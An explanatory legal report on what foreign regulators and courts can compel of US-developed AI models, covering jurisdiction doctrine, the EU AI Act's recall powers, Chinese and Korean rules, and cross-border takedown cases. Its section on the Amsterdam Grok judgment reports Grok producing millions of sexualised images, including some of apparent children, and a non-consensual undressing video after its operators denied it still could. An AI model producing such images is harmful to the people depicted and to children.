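# What foreign restriction orders can and cannot do to AI models developed in the United States

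## The parts of a US frontier model that a foreign order might target

A restriction order is a binding demand by a regulator or court that a company limit, suspend, withdraw or recall an AI model or one of its functions. Authorities in Italy, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Malaysia have issued such orders against AI services. A few US companies make many of the most capable models, known as frontier models, so a government that wants to restrict one is often dealing with a company based in another country, with most of its computers there too.

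The *ordering state* is the country, or the EU, that issues the order. The *home state* is the country where the developer is based and trains the model, which here means the United States. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a typical case. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as the location of its head office.

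An order against "the model" could mean an order against several different things, in different places and under different people's control.

### From training run to downloaded copy

A model begins with a training run. The developer passes enormous amounts of text, images and other data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, and the process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The developer's staff direct the run, but often on machines that belong to a cloud company. Anthropic, for example, owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company that owns the machines may therefore also be able to stop a run.

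Most states that might issue a restriction order have no frontier training run on their soil. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that only a few countries have the chips, energy supply and technical talent to develop frontier systems, and that data centres in most other countries lack the chips even to run finished models for advanced uses. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite an industry estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. That figure covers computing in general, so it is only a rough guide to where frontier training happens.

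The training run produces a file of weights, the numbers that make the model work. Even a large model's weights fit on a few ordinary disks. A developer that keeps its weights private stores them on servers that it or its cloud partner controls. Unlike a factory, the file can be in several places at once. The developer can copy it to another continent in hours, and deleting one copy leaves the rest untouched.

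Most people use a frontier model as a hosted model, which they reach over the internet without ever holding the weights. Their questions go to a data centre, where a server runs the model and sends back the answers. Each of these data centres therefore needs its own copy of the weights. Suppose a developer serves customers from both Virginia and Frankfurt. If a German authority seized the Frankfurt machines, the Virginia copy would keep running, and the developer could send European traffic there, with slightly slower answers.

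The developer of a hosted model also shares control over it with others. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends it questions. For Anthropic, which develops Claude, cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A bank in Munich might buy Claude through its existing Amazon account. Amazon would then be an intermediary between Anthropic and the bank, and an order could go to Amazon as well as to Anthropic.

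Developers usually infer a user's country from the connection's internet address, which is fairly reliable unless the user hides it. A VPN (virtual private network) sends the user's traffic through an encrypted link to another server, so the website receives that server's address instead of the user's. A person in Milan can use a VPN to appear to be in Zurich or Chicago.

Some developers also publish the weights of a model, often a smaller one than their best. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Whoever holds a copy controls it, and the developer cannot shut it off. Copies may be in many countries, and nobody keeps a full list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users there increasingly build altered versions as well as running the originals.

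### Making a rule, applying it and compelling obedience

Whether a foreign state has "jurisdiction" over any of this is three questions, and the answers can differ. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the distinctions as they appear in the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute:

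- *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is the authority to make law that applies to certain people, property or conduct. The EU uses it when it passes a statute on chatbots available in Europe.
- *Jurisdiction to adjudicate* is the authority to apply law to a person or thing, mainly through courts and tribunals. An Italian court uses it when it hears a case against a US developer.
- *Jurisdiction to enforce* is the authority to use state power to compel compliance. Police use it when they carry a server out of a building.

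The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts punishing non-compliance as enforcement, so enforcement includes taking money from a developer's bank account to pay a fine, as well as using physical force.

The classic authority on the difference is a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the authorities asked the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison for manslaughter. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he did on a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the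 forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

In its judgment of September 1927, the court held that a state cannot enforce its laws abroad: it "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it. The court was far more permissive about prescribing and adjudicating, where it said international law left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their own laws, in their own courts, to events abroad. It ruled for Turkey because it found no rule forbidding the prosecution, and it rejected France's argument that Turkey needed a rule allowing it. The court also gave weight to where the harm occurred. Demons had stood on a French deck, but the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish soil.

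But Turkey could punish Demons only because he was in Turkey. According to France, the court in Constantinople had relied on an article of the Turkish penal code that applied to a foreigner who committed an offence abroad "provided that he is arrested in Turkey". If the *Lotus* had turned back for Marseille, Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him.

Lawyers today tend to require more than the absence of a prohibition before a state may make law on a matter. The Restatement (Fourth), as Ryngaert explains, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate, which usually means territory, nationality, national security or a crime that all states have an interest in suppressing. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook, reproduces two of the relevant sections on territory, which allow a state to make law for conduct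 within its territory and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect within it.

A US developer with millions of European customers clearly fits under either heading, wherever its servers are, but weaker connections are less clear. Ryngaert criticises the Restatement for leaving "genuine connection" largely undefined, and he doubts that every territorial link is strong enough. His example is a payment between foreigners whose only link to the United States is that a US bank clears the dollars. A developer that refuses European customers but has a few who get in through VPNs might similarly argue that its connection to Europe is too weak.

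General international law probably does not require the ordering state to hold back, even if the United States has the greater interest in a company based there. Some US courts have weighed the interests of the countries involved in competition cases, and an earlier version of the Restatement treated this balancing as an international duty. Ryngaert looked for enough state practice to support such a duty and did not find it. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1988, in a case about wood pulp producers. Ryngaert does think that broader principles, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing a right, can still restrain a state that reaches too far. A developer could invoke those principles, but they offer much weaker protection than the rule against enforcement abroad.

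The EU may lawfully write rules for a model that runs in Virginia, and a European authority may find that the developer has broken them. But European officials may not enter the Virginia data centre and turn off the machines. The *Lotus* rule also seems to bar them from breaking in remotely, given the words "in any form". They can order the developer to turn the machines off, or to stop serving Europeans from them, but the order works only if the developer has some reason to obey.

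### Three levers for an ordering state

Richardson and colleagues make a similar point about data centres. A government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, and several governments may claim the same one. They argue that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The effect of a foreign order against a US model depends on the same three factors.

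**The market.** A developer that wants to keep selling in a country has a reason to obey its regulators, even when they cannot force it to. Foreign sales matter to US developers. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). The rest, somewhat more than a third, was spread over many countries. The EU can threaten a developer with the loss of many customers, but a small country acting alone threatens so little revenue that the developer may find it cheaper to leave than to change the model.

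**Companies and assets inside the territory.** The *Lotus* rule does not protect anything on the ordering state's own soil, including a local subsidiary, a bank account, servers, or an intermediary such as an internet provider or a cloud reseller. Intermediaries can matter even when the developer has no local office, because they handle its money as well as its traffic. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports from the company's draft filing that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and that Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it on Anthropic's behalf.

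It is harder to say how much an ordering state gains from having data centres at home, because US companies run so many of them. Richardson and colleagues compiled public information on 775 built or planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of investment was 56%. These numbers are rough, because the researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and could not identify any operator for projects worth 36% of the total investment.

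They conclude that building data centres locally does not guarantee a country control over them, since the United States can give orders to a US operator wherever it works. That is correct, but the host country can also compel the operator. A US operator in Frankfurt has staff and buildings in Germany, so German authorities can compel it without anyone's permission. If Washington and Berlin gave it opposite instructions, it would have to disobey one of them. Most countries have no advanced data centres, so they can target only their internet providers, app stores and whatever local business the developer does.

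**The home state's cooperation.** The *Lotus* rule makes an exception when the home state gives permission, either in a treaty or case by case. If a US court agreed to enforce a foreign judgment, or a US agency acted on a foreign regulator's request, American officials could take enforcement steps in Virginia that European officials may not take there. Home-state cooperation is the only one of the three that could compel a developer with no foreign customers or assets, but the ordering state cannot use it unless the United States agrees.

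### An invented example

It helps to have one developer on which to try out the rules and the arithmetic. The following company is invented, and so are all its numbers:

- It is a US company that trains its models in the United States.
- Its worldwide turnover is €40 billion a year, of which €8 billion comes from the EU.
- It has 20 million users in the EU.
- It runs its main model, a hosted one, on servers in Virginia and Frankfurt.
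- It has also released a smaller open-weight model, which people have downloaded two million times.

The EU therefore accounts for a fifth of the company's turnover, an average of €400 a year for each EU user. The company could survive losing that revenue, but it would be a large loss. German authorities could enter the Frankfurt data centre immediately with the right warrant. They could reach the Virginia data centre only if the company complied or the US helped. To act against the two million downloaded copies, they would first have to find out who has them.

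## When a foreign law covers a model made in the United States

Before the EU can order the invented company to restrict its model, it has to show that EU law applies to the company. The main law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act has different rules for AI *systems* and for *general-purpose AI models*. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model is a trained model that can do many tasks and be built into many products.

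### Placing a model on the EU market

Article 2 of the AI Act, as amended, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. It makes no difference where the model was trained or where the servers are.

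*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, and a free chatbot counts as well as a paid one.

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) lists ways a company can place a model on the market. It can offer the model through a cloud service or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model). It can also put the model inside a chatbot or a phone app, upload the weights to a public website, or copy them onto a customer's machines. The invented company placed its main model on the market the day it opened the service to Europeans, and its smaller model when it posted the weights where Europeans could download them. Moving the Frankfurt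 servers to Virginia would not take either model outside the Act.

EU law can also cover a model that reaches the EU indirectly. Suppose a US company sells access to its model only to a firm in Singapore, which uses it to build a translation app and launches the app in Spain. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market once the app is on sale there. The US company would be the model's provider unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the Singapore firm would be the provider.

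The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. It also says that a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which could cause large-scale harm because of their capabilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites an estimate that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, far less than frontier developers spend. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission's guidelines rule out the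 argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The developer must meet the duties while the Commission considers its case.

### The wider rule for AI systems

Article 2 extends further for systems than for models, because it also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system for something other than private purposes. Suppose a recruitment firm in New York ranks applicants with a program on its own computers and sends the shortlist to a client in Paris. The Act can apply to the New York firm because the client uses the program's output in the EU, even though nobody has supplied the program there.

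The EU AI Act's rule on output used in the EU applies to "providers and deployers of AI systems", as Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows, and does not mention models. A US developer that has never supplied its model in the EU, directly or through another company's product, therefore does not become a model provider under the Act just because some of the model's answers are used in the EU.

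The difference matters less for a company that sells its own chatbot, because it provides both a system and a model. Under the July 2026 amendments, only the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, supervises systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. For these systems, the AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which normally checks products on sale in its own country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The Commission can therefore act against both the invented company's chatbot and the model inside it.

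For now, though, the model rules give the Commission a firmer basis for an order than the system rules do. The procedure for cases about systems was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

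### A representative in the EU

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there in writing before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the article's wording. Friedl (2025) finds similar duties in EU laws on data protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices.

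The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies of them for ten years and helps the authorities with their investigations, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. The AI Office can approach the representative in addition to or instead of the provider, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why, even though the provider pays it.

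Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the model has systemic risk. The invented company might be exempt for its smaller model, depending on the licence, but not for its main one. Mätzler concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have already appointed a representative. He founded a firm that acts as a representative, so he stands to benefit if companies take the duty seriously, but his reading matches the text of Article 54.

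A representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe but little power over the model. A small legal office in Dublin cannot turn off servers in Virginia, and it may hold none of the developer's money. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models also fall on the provider, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets authorities hold the representative liable.

### What the Commission can request

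Once the Act covers a model, Article 93 gives the Commission its main power to intervene. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53 (technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data) or with Article 54;
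- mitigate a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out the requested measure, so the request is in practice an order.

The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request mitigation, but to request a withdrawal or recall, it only has to consider that step necessary and appropriate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, treats removal from the market as the most extreme step on a rising scale. A court would probably agree, because the EU's principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose a milder measure if one would work. But Article 93 itself does not require the Commission to try milder measures first.

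Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents. The Commission could fine a developer that failed to report an incident. But to demand a change under Article 93, it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, or else justify restricting the model's sale.

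Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may start a *structured dialogue*, which means formal talks with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to address that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Suppose an evaluation showed that the invented company's model was helping users break into computer networks. The company might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity it had checked. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the company would avoid a recall. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

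The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If a provider breaks its binding commitments, the Commission can reopen a closed fining case. A provider that faces a fine can see the evidence and gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulation sets out no equivalent steps for a provider that faces a withdrawal or recall. That provider would have to rely on the general right to be heard under EU law.

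The regulation also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. Where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. A provider might object that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not contain. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban on sales is arguably not a procedure for either. The EU courts would have to decide whether the objection is right.

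### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report that Cornelißen quotes. The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU, although whether the Act applies to a particular version may depend on whether it is available there.

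By late November the Commission had not announced any Article 93 request. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described the Commission as still gathering information about incidents. He also reported that campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament had urged it in an open letter to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so it could have made one privately, but Uuk's account does not suggest that it did.

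### What it would mean to recall a model

The Act leaves unclear what a recall of a model would involve. Article 93 uses the words "withdraw" and "recall" for models without explaining them, and Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. *Withdrawal* is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. *Recall* is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments added other definitions to the article but did not extend these two to models.

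A court would probably start from the definitions of withdrawal and recall for AI systems, since they are in the same law. Those definitions would be fairly easy to apply to a hosted model. If the invented company cut off European access to its main model, it would stop new supply and end existing use at the same time, so withdrawal and recall would have much the same effect.

Withdrawal and recall differ when customers have their own copies. Suppose a hospital in Lyon runs the model on its own servers under a licence. A withdrawal would stop the company from supplying more hospitals, while a recall would also require it to try to get the Lyon copy deleted or disabled. The contract would determine whether the company could insist on this. If the hospital has built a diagnostic tool on the model, Article 93 does not settle whether the tool must also be removed, because the request goes to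 the model's provider, not the hospital.

A recall may not cover private users, because the definition refers to systems in the hands of deployers, and people who use AI for private purposes are not deployers. Under a literal reading, a recall would cover a company that had downloaded the smaller open-weight model for its business, but not a student who had downloaded it for fun.

It can also be unclear whether an order covers a new version of a model. The Commission's 2025 questions and answers on general-purpose models state that different stages of a model's development are not different models. That would help the Commission if the company trained a recalled model a little further and released it under a new name, but it helps less in deciding when a successor has changed enough to need a new order.

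Both definitions refer to measures *aiming* at a result, so a developer might comply by making a serious effort, even if some copies survive. For widely downloaded weights, such an effort may be the only kind of recall a provider could carry out. If the company's own chatbot had broken the rules for systems, the Commission could avoid much of the uncertainty by acting against the chatbot as a system.

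### China's rules for services from abroad

China's main rules regulate AI services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. Article 2 applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures would therefore cover the invented company's chatbot if it were open to the public in China, but not its training runs in the United States or a private tool for its staff in Shanghai.

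China requires the output of a covered service to respect "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Some US developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not offer their models in mainland China.

Under Article 20, when a service provided to China from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC is to notify the relevant institutions, which then take technical and other necessary measures against it. The article does not name the institutions or the measures, but the obvious method is for Chinese network operators to block the service's addresses. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already had a similar procedure for prohibited information from abroad. Article 20 does not require the CAC to contact the developer.

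Later rules have added to these powers. Since 1 September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, so a foreign service that fails to do this also breaks the rules. The Cybersecurity Law already let the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that had seriously harmed China's critical information infrastructure. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 extended this power to foreign activities that endanger China's cybersecurity more generally, if the consequences are serious. That could apply to a developer whose agents broke into Chinese networks, but probably not to one whose chatbot only gave forbidden answers.

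The EU and China therefore rely on different people to carry out an order. Article 93 is addressed to the provider, and the Commission needs the provider to act because only the provider can make changes such as retraining the model or removing one dangerous function while leaving the rest available. Article 20 mainly involves blocking the connection, which Chinese operators can do inside China without the developer's help. This also keeps China within the *Lotus* rule against enforcement abroad. Blocking can keep Chinese users away from a service, but it cannot make the model safer or affect weights that somebody in China has already downloaded.

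### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. An AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it passes any of several size thresholds, including annual revenue of 1 trillion won and an average of a million daily users in Korea. The agent deals with the Ministry of Science and ICT on matters such as the company's safety measures. If the agent breaks the law while doing so, the breach counts as the company's own.

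The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the penalties are small. The maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, about €18,000. The invented company, with €40 billion in annual turnover, takes in that much roughly every 15 seconds. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A developer of that size would appoint an agent to keep doing business in Korea, much more than to avoid the fine.

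## Whether an order can change the model for users in other countries

A state whose law covers a US developer can limit an order to its own territory or apply it worldwide. Spain, for example, could order the developer to change its service only for people in Spain, or for people in Brazil and Texas too. A worldwide order does not involve sending officials abroad, so it probably does not break the *Lotus* rule against enforcement on foreign soil. The dispute is whether jurisdiction to prescribe lets one state decide what a company does for people in other countries.

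Most court disputes over whether an order can apply to users in other countries have involved search results and social media posts. Those cases are an imperfect guide to AI because a court can identify a particular link or post, while a model generates new output each time.

### Four cases on search results and posts

In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to apply the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain links removed from the results of a search for their name, on every version of its search engine. Google had removed the links only from its European sites, such as google.fr, so anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. It later offered to hide them from everyone who appeared to be in the same country as the person who had asked for the removal. The CNIL thought this was not enough and fined Google €100,000. Google challenged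 the fine in court.

The EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU, largely sided with Google in September 2019. It accepted that a link seen outside the EU can harm a person inside it, and that EU lawmakers could therefore require worldwide removal. But it found that they had not done so, because nothing in the text of EU data protection law extended the right beyond the member states. Many other countries either do not recognise the right or balance it differently against access to information. Google had to remove the links throughout the EU, but not elsewhere, and at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from finding them.

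The CJEU added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either. A national authority may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information by its own country's standards. France's highest administrative court nevertheless annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020, finding that the CNIL had not done this weighing and that no French statute provided for removal outside the EU.

Nine days after its Google ruling, the CJEU decided *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leading Austrian Green politician, wanted Facebook to remove a user's post that insulted her and that Austrian courts found defamatory. Anyone in the world could read the post, according to *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*, an account of the case by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig. After an Austrian court issued a first order, Facebook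 blocked the post only in Austria.

The EU directive in this case limits what courts can demand from companies that host other people's content, but the European Audiovisual Observatory explains that it sets no territorial limit on court orders. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) therefore held in its *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) that an Austrian court could give its order worldwide effect, provided that it respected international law. As in the Google ruling, EU law neither required a worldwide order nor prohibited one.

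The Austrian order did end up applying worldwide, partly because Facebook stopped contesting its scope. Facebook first asked to limit the order to Austria when it appealed, and the appeal court refused. It then dropped the point before the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof), according to the court's notice, *Worldwide obligation of Facebook to cease and desist*. In *No “Censor for the World”*, Kettemann, Kreml and colleagues (2020) argue that the decision is not even a good precedent for worldwide removal in defamation cases. They seem right, since the Supreme Court never had to decide whether Austrian law on insults should control what a Canadian can read.

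Canada's Supreme Court did decide the point, in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own and using its trade secrets to make a rival device. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and customers abroad could still find it. A Canadian court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

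Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm to Equustek. They also thought most countries would regard Datalink's conduct as wrong. Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if it forced Google to break another country's law.

Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. The judge relied on Section 230, a US statute that protects internet companies from liability for content that other people create. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift its order, and the court refused in 2018. It reasoned that Google could obey the order without breaking US law, because the California ruling still allowed Google to keep the websites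 out of its results. Google could therefore still be punished in Canada for disobeying the order, even though Equustek could not ask an American court to enforce it.

The Australian case had the opposite outcome. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney, and video of it spread on X (formerly Twitter). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X Corp to remove 65 posts. X Corp hid them from users in Australia, but Australians with VPNs could still watch, so the regulator asked the Federal Court to make X Corp hide the posts from everyone. The court granted a short temporary order but refused to extend it in May. The law required "all reasonable steps" to remove material, and Justice Kennett did not think it was reasonable to decide what people around the world could see. He also had expert evidence that a US court would be very unlikely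 to enforce such an order. The regulator dropped the case in June.

### The arguments for and against worldwide orders

The best argument for a worldwide order is that a local block can leave most of the harm in place. When somebody posts a fake nude image of a woman in Utrecht, hiding it from Dutch users does little for her if her relatives in Antwerp and her employer in London can still see it. The CJEU accepted this in the Google case when it said that searches outside the EU can affect a person inside it. Equustek had a similar problem because Datalink had foreign customers.

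If one state can issue worldwide orders, every state can. If an Austrian court can order an insult removed for readers in Canada, it is hard to explain why a Chinese regulator enforcing "core socialist values" could not order a US developer to stop its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen killings with people in Paris. A developer that obeyed every such order would have to follow the strictest government on each subject, so its users would be restricted by governments they have no vote in.

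This objection is very strong when countries disagree about what should be legal, as they do about political speech, and much weaker for child sexual abuse images, which almost every country bans. A worldwide order also seems easier to justify when it protects an identifiable person in the ordering state than when it protects that state's idea of good public debate. The courts have not adopted this distinction as a formal test, but it fits *Equustek* and the Australian case reasonably well.

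The same problem could arise under Article 93 of the AI Act. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern supply on the EU market, so an EU withdrawal would not end Americans' access to the hypothetical company's model.

It is less clear whether a request to mitigate a systemic risk can require changes for users outside the EU. If the model helped people break into computer networks and the company fixed the problem only for users in the EU, a hacker in Brazil could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission might argue that the risk to the EU remains until the company changes the model everywhere. The Google ruling weakens that argument, because the CJEU wanted a clear sign that lawmakers meant the duty to extend outside the EU, and Article 93 contains none.

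### The Amsterdam judgment on Grok

A Dutch court has already had to decide how far an order against an AI tool can extend. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

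Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, asked for an urgent ban in a *kort geding*, a fast procedure in which a single judge gives a provisional ruling. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), delivered on 26 March, granted most of the request.

The defendants agreed that Grok should not make such images and argued that they had already fixed the problem. In a letter of 6 March, their lawyers categorically denied that Grok still allowed it. Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without any check that he had consented. The defendants also told the court that Grok could not produce child abuse images, but that no one could guarantee this completely. They argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so he could order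 xAI to prevent the images whether or not it was also liable for them.

All three defendants were based outside the Netherlands, so the judge needed a legal basis to hear the claims against each. X.AI LLC is xAI's company in California, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC) is the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

| Defendant | Its role | Jurisdiction over undressing images | Jurisdiction over child abuse images | What the court banned |
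|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC, California | Develops and provides Grok | EU data protection law (GDPR), because it controls Dutch residents' data | Dutch procedural law, because the claims are connected | Undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their consent; making or distributing child abuse images in the Netherlands |
| X Corp, Texas | Runs X outside the European Economic Area and the UK | Dutch procedural law, because the claims are connected | None for its conduct abroad | Offering Grok within X while Grok breaches the undressing ban |
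| XIUC, Ireland | Runs X in the European Economic Area and the UK | GDPR, because it controls Dutch users' data | EU rules on civil cases, because the harm occurs in the Netherlands | Offering Grok within X while Grok breaches either ban |

The GDPR lets people use the courts of the country where they live to sue a company that controls their data. The judge treated Offlimits as the person whose data was at stake, which is odd, because the GDPR gives that status only to human beings. An appeal court might well examine this more closely. The connected claims are a weaker basis for the judge's power over X Corp than they may look, because they depend mainly on Offlimits making the same claims against two other companies.

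The judge limited his power over X Corp, which does not offer X in the Netherlands. He reasoned that if X Corp helps spread a fake nude image of a Dutch resident in Texas, the harm still occurs in the Netherlands, where that person lives. A computer-generated child has no place of residence, so he held that a Dutch court cannot rule on whether distributing images of fictional people outside the Netherlands is lawful. He therefore had no jurisdiction to include child abuse images in X Corp's ban, although he had found earlier in the judgment that he had jurisdiction over that claim because of its connection to the others. XIUC did not get the same exemption, because it helps to provide X in the Netherlands.

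The penalty is €100,000 for each day or part of a day that a defendant fails to comply, up to €10 million. The judge's reasoning mentions a single €10 million maximum, but the orders at the end set one for each defendant, so the three companies together risk €30 million. A defendant that never complied would reach its maximum after 100 days and owe nothing more unless Offlimits obtained another order. The invented company in this report takes in about €22 million a day in the EU, so €10 million is less than half a day of its EU turnover.

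### A ban that depends on where the victim lives

The ban on child abuse images applies to what X.AI does in the Netherlands, so X.AI could in principle comply by changing Grok only for Dutch users. The undressing ban applies to images of people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. The court makes the same distinction in its summary of the case in the Dutch original, *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026).

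Suppose a user in Chicago uploads a photo of a former colleague and asks Grok to undress her. Grok can estimate where the user is, but it can't tell from the photo whether the woman lives in the Netherlands or Belgium. Blocking every user in the Netherlands would therefore not stop Grok from making such images of people who live there. The country has about 18 million residents, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and any photo might show one of them.

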